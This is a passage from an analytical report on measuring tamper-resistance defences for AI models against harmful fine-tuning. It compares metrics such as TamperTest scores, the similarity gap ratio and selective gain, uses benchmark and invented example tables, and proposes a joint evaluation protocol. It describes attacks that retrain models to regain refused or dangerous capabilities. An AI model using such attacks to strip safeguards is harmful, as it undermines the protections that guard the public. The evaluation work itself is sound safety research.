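Testing throughout the attack distinguishes a model that stays safe for 400 steps from one that fails after 50, even if both end up equally unsafe. The integral multiplies safety by capability at each step, which can give a different result from multiplying their averages. Suppose a model is safe but useless for the first half of the attack, then capable but unsafe for the second half. Its average safety and average capability are both 0.5, so multiplying the averages gives 0.25. The integral is 0 because the model was never safe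 and capable at the same time.

| Rank | Model | Defence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Phi-3-Mini | None | 0.358 |
| 2 | Qwen3 1.7B | None | 0.334 |
| 3 | Llama 3 8B | LAT | 0.321 |
| 4 | Llama 3.2 3B | None | 0.320 |
| 5 | Llama 3.1 8B | None | 0.316 |
| 6 | Llama 3 8B | RR | 0.297 |
| 7 | Qwen3 4B | None | 0.284 |
| 8 | Qwen3 0.6B | None | 0.277 |
| 9 | Gemma 2 2B | None | 0.212 |
| 10 | Llama 3.2 1B | None | 0.194 |
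| 11 | Llama 3 8B | TAR | 0.145 |

TAR had an average safety of 0.917 but came last, since its average capability was only 0.144. The high safety figure is also misleading, because it means the TAR model answered about 8% of the biosecurity questions correctly, when guessing would give 25%. A model that had only lost the knowledge would do better than that, so this one was probably failing to give valid answers. If every question had four options, a model that always guessed would have a safety of 0.75, a capability of 0.25 and a score of 0.19. The smallest Llama model scored about the same as this guessing model, and TAR scored lower.

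The ranking near the top means little. LAT beat the undefended Llama 3.1 model by 0.005, but changing one training setting moved the undefended model's score by 0.022. The defended models are also versions of Llama 3 rather than Llama 3.1. Each test had only 100 questions, so an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of five percentage points.

General knowledge affects the score too. If a model answers the same share $a$ of dangerous and harmless questions correctly, its score is $a(1-a)$, which is highest at $a = 0.5$. Above 0.5, learning more about everything would lower the score. This might be why the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model ranked below the 1.7-billion-parameter one.

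The larger problem for legitimate users is that TamperTest measures capability during an attack. A model built to collapse under harmful training, as CTRAP is, would get a low score even if training on a hospital's harmless data never triggered the collapse. A model that no training could change would keep its starting safety and capability for all 500 steps. One of the four attacks begins with harmless text, but Dahlgren and Muhamed don't measure whether the model learns anything from it.

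### The similarity gap ratio

Another kind of score compares the defended model with its original after the same attack. *IMMA* (2023), which describes a way to stop image generators from relearning a chosen object or artistic style, introduced the similarity gap ratio:

$$\text{SGR} = \frac{U(\text{original}) - U(\text{defended})}{U(\text{original})}$$

Here $U$ is a model's performance after someone adapts it to the harmful task. For an image generator, $U$ is the similarity between the model's images and a set of reference images. *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* multiplies this ratio by 100 and uses the result, the relative gap $G$, as its main score. A negative ratio means that the defended model learned the harmful task better than the original.

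The ratio does not measure the defence's effect on harmless uses. In one experiment, *IMMA* retrained models to draw a particular object they could no longer draw, such as a parachute. A classifier then recognised the object in 45.5% of the undefended models' images and 2.2% of the defended models' images, averaged over ten objects. With these accuracies as $U$, the ratio is 0.95. But the defence also made the models worse at drawing the other nine objects, for which recognition fell from 70.6% to 49.3%.

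The ratio can also be high because the attack barely worked on the original model. For cassette players, the classifier recognised only 10 of the undefended model's 500 images and 1 of the defended model's, which gives a ratio of 0.90. *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* found the same problem when it tested CLAMP on a small language model. After an ordinary attack, the defended model gave harmful replies 1.2% of the time and the ratio was 0.80, which implies a rate of only about 6% for the original. A stronger attack raised the rates to 60% for the defended model and 58% for the original, and the ratio fell to −0.04.

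Guessing distorts the ratio in the other direction. Nguyen and colleagues added BECON to a method that removes chosen knowledge from a model, then tried to teach the model biosecurity again. After three passes through the data, the model answered 51% of the WMDP questions correctly without BECON and 26% with it. Guessing gives 25%, so the model with BECON had relearned almost nothing, but the ratio of 0.49 makes BECON look about half effective. Subtracting 25 points from both accuracies raises the ratio to 0.96.

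The ratio can even fall without any gain for the attacker. When an attacker slightly altered the training images for one artist's style, the ratio on one similarity measure dropped from 0.41 to 0.28. About half of that drop came from the original model learning the style worse (similarity fell from 0.62 to 0.56), and the rest came from the defended model learning it better (0.37 to 0.41). *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* therefore reports absolute results alongside its ratios, and other evaluators should do the same.

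*IMMA* also has a version that takes harmless learning into account. An evaluator trains the defended and undefended models to draw the same new thing and measures the similarity $s$ between their images. Doing this for the blocked concept and for other concepts gives

$$\text{RSGR} = \frac{s_{\text{other}} - s_{\text{blocked}}}{s_{\text{other}}}$$

The score is high if the defence changes what the model learns about the blocked concept much more than what it learns about others. With one similarity measure, the score averaged between 0.28 and 0.47, depending on how users trained the model. This comes closer to combining resistance with learnability, but a positive score shows only that the defence affected other concepts less than the blocked one. If $s_{\text{other}}$ were 0.5 and $s_{\text{blocked}}$ were 0.25, the score would be a fairly high 0.5, even though the defence had greatly changed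 what users got when they taught the model something harmless.

### An example with four measures

The three models in this table are invented. Safety is the share of harmful requests a model refuses after an attack, and capability is its accuracy on a general test before any further training. Learnability and correctability are relative to the undefended model, which therefore scores 1 on both.

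| Measure | Undefended | Frozen | Selective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety after attack | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Capability | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Learnability | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Correctability | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| Safety × capability | 0.090 | 0.464 | 0.330 |
| The same × learnability | 0.090 | 0.139 | 0.314 |
| The same × correctability | 0.090 | 0.007 | 0.219 |

The frozen model, which hardly responds to any training, scores highest by a wide margin when the score covers only safety and capability. If the score also includes learnability, the selective model comes first, because the hospital could teach it the diagnosis codes almost as well as it could teach the original. Including correctability puts the frozen model last, behind a model with almost no protection.

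Averaging the four measures instead of multiplying them would give the undefended model 0.69 and the selective model 0.70, even though the undefended model refuses only 15% of harmful requests after an attack. Multiplication prevents high scores for learnability and correctability from making up for that low refusal rate.

### Cut-offs and trade-off plots

An evaluator can also require a minimum on some measures and rank the models that pass by another, instead of multiplying the scores. TamperBench similarly discards attacks that reduce a model's general ability by more than 10%. A developer might accept only defences that keep at least 90% of the original model's capability. In the example, the minimum would be 0.54, so both defended models would pass and the frozen one would rank higher on safety.

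A minimum for learnability would fix this. Wang and colleagues propose a related rule for agents that modify themselves. An agent should reject any change that would push its response to correction below a set level, called a learnability floor. A developer could apply the same rule to a defence. A floor of 0.5 for correctability would exclude the frozen model and admit the selective one, whereas a floor of 0.8 would admit only the undefended model. Because the choice of floor affects which models pass, a developer should set it before seeing the results. A floor can also admit one model and exclude a nearly identical one that falls just below it.

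An evaluator can avoid choosing weights or floors by plotting each model as a point, with one measure on each axis. The reader can then rule out any model that another beats on both measures. But the choice of measures matters more here than how they are combined. With safety on one axis and capability on the other, the frozen model beats the selective one on both, so the reader would rule out the selective model. Replacing capability with correctability would show a tradeoff between more protection and easier repair.

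Plots can also compare a single defence at several strengths. The developer can then see how much correctability is lost with each gain in protection, and stop before the loss becomes unacceptable. With four measures, however, a complete comparison needs six two-way plots, and a model can look good in most of them while failing badly on one measure.

### Comparing costs

Safety, learnability and correctability scores all depend on how long the evaluator trains the model. An alternative is to fix the result and measure what it costs to reach. For the attack, the target might be compliance with half of the poison requests. For the correction, it might be answers to 90% of clinicians' overdose questions with the other refusals intact. If $A$ and $K$ are the costs of the attack and the correction on the undefended model, and $A^*$ and $K^*$ are the costs on the defended one, the defence's selective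 gain is

$$\frac{A^*/A}{K^*/K}$$

Suppose a defence makes the attack take 10 times as much effort and the correction 8 times as much. Its selective gain is $10/8 = 1.25$. Most of the tenfold increase in protection that the developer could advertise comes from making the model harder for everyone to change. In the earlier quadratic example, the defence slowed both the attack and the policy update about a hundredfold, so its selective gain was 1.

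Zheng and colleagues published one such ratio, the relative immunization ratio, which uses condition numbers instead of measured effort. They divide the factor by which a defence raises the harmful task's condition number by the corresponding factor for the permitted task. In a house-price experiment, a defence trained only to obstruct the harmful task had a ratio of 1.24. Their full method, which also made the permitted task easier, had a ratio of 356.

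A high ratio doesn't guarantee much protection, though. Another method in the same experiment had a ratio of 93 but raised the harmful task's condition number only 1.5-fold. Nearly all of the ratio came from making the permitted task easier to learn. Selective gain has the same weakness, so an evaluator should always report the two measurements behind it as well.

The absolute costs also matter. If the attack and the correction each cost $20 on the original model, the defence in the illustration would raise those costs to $200 and $160, which most attackers and most hospitals could still pay. A defence that made the attack 1,000 times as costly and the correction 800 times as costly would have the same selective gain of 1.25, but the attack would cost $20,000 and the correction $16,000. Those costs might deter some attackers and would discourage a small hospital.

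Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) suggest in *Self-Destructing Models* that adapting the protected model should take so much data or computation that an attacker would rather train a model from scratch. Making attacks harder than that would gain nothing, while making correction any harder would still burden the hospital. The useful limit is even lower if the attacker can download an equally capable model with no defence.

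If a correction hasn't reached its target when the budget runs out, the evaluator knows only that it needs more than the budget. The evaluator can then give only an upper limit for the selective gain, and should report it as one.

### Is a single score worth having?

A developer searching for the best defence settings with software needs to give it a number to maximise. The product of all four measures would be a better choice than the harm score alone, which TamperBench's search used. Announcing a single score in advance also makes it harder for a developer to test a defence in many ways and publicise only the flattering results.

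However, the score's weights are value judgements. The simple product ranks the frozen model, which nobody can correct, below the undefended one, which anyone can attack. That ranking seems right for the hospital's assistant, but it may be wrong for a model with knowledge that could help someone cause a pandemic, whose developer might accept mistaken refusals that nobody can repair.

Dahlgren and Muhamed allow for such differences by raising safety and capability to different powers. In the four-measure example, cubing safety moves the frozen model ahead of the undefended one. The selective model stays first until the exponent on safety reaches about 13. It therefore beats the frozen model under any reasonable choice of weights, but the order of the frozen and undefended models depends on that choice. Anyone who publishes a combined score could run this check in a few minutes.

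Multiplication can also count one fault twice. If a model responds poorly to all training, its learnability and correctability will both be low, and both will lower the product. Measurement errors build up too. If each of the four measures has an independent error of 10%, the product has an error of about 20%, which could easily reverse the order of two similar defences.

A combined score is useful for searching through defence settings if it includes learnability and correctability and the developer sets minimum levels for both. It is a poor basis for deciding whether to release a model, because a well-protected model that is hard to correct can get the same score as a weakly protected one that is easy to correct. For that decision, the developer should publish the separate measures. Nguyen and colleagues already report BECON's attack resistance, utility and learnability side by side, so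 readers can see that its protection came with some loss of mathematical ability.

### A minimal joint evaluation

The separate measures are comparable only if they come from the same model. An evaluator should start every test from a copy of the defended checkpoint that the developer intends to release. Otherwise the developer could report the attack robustness of a strong version of the defence and the learnability of a mild one. The undefended control should have the same safety training without the defence.

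The evaluator then gives each model five kinds of training:

- harmful fine-tuning
- a harmless task far from the refused subject, such as diagnosis codes for broken bones
- a harmless task close to it, such as codes for poisonings
- a policy update that adds a refusal, such as declining questions about secretly sedating someone
- a policy update that removes one, such as answering clinicians' overdose questions

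All five should have the same maximum budget of examples and training steps, and the same freedom to search for good settings. Testing the models at regular intervals, as TamperTest does during attacks, would show how quickly each kind of training works and its final effect. The evaluator could then use the same runs to calculate how much training was needed to reach each target. The corrective-batch tests proposed by Wang and colleagues could also measure early on how strongly the model responds to a correction.

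After each policy update, the evaluator tests the model with newly worded questions and with requests whose answers should not have changed. Requests on unrelated subjects, such as weapons, show whether the change spread further.

Researchers have already used most of these parts, but in separate studies:

| Part | Existing use | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful and harmless training of the same defended model | Nguyen and colleagues with BECON, Yi and colleagues with CTRAP | Policy updates on that model |
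| Undefended control | Hossain and colleagues for attacks, Yi and colleagues for attacks and harmless tasks | A control for policy updates |
| Regular tests during training | Dahlgren and Muhamed, for attacks | The same tests during legitimate training with a matched budget |
| Harmless task far from the refused subject | Nguyen and colleagues, with film reviews, news and mathematics | Harder specialist tasks |
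| Harmless task close to the refused subject | Medical exam questions in Asif and Amiri's tests are the nearest case | A task about the refused subject itself |
| Added refusal | Zhao and colleagues and Wu and colleagues, on models without a tamper defence | A test on a defended model |
| Removed refusal | Studies that repair over-refusal in ordinary models | A test on a defended model |
| Checks for unwanted spread | Wu and colleagues count harmless prompts answered after adding a policy | Checks after both updates on a defended model |
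| Repeated seeds | Nguyen and colleagues use three with mixed data, and Zheng and colleagues use five on house prices | Repeats for every kind of training |

Five kinds of training on two models with three random seeds would take 30 runs. That is fewer than TamperBench uses for most pairs of model and attack, since it tries 40 combinations of settings for each. Searching for the best settings would add runs, especially for the attack, where a weak search would make the defence look better than it is. An evaluator with little computing power could search on one seed and repeat only the best settings on the other two. Writing the policy updates and their test questions would probably take more effort than the training, because someone with medical knowledge has to decide which answers should change.
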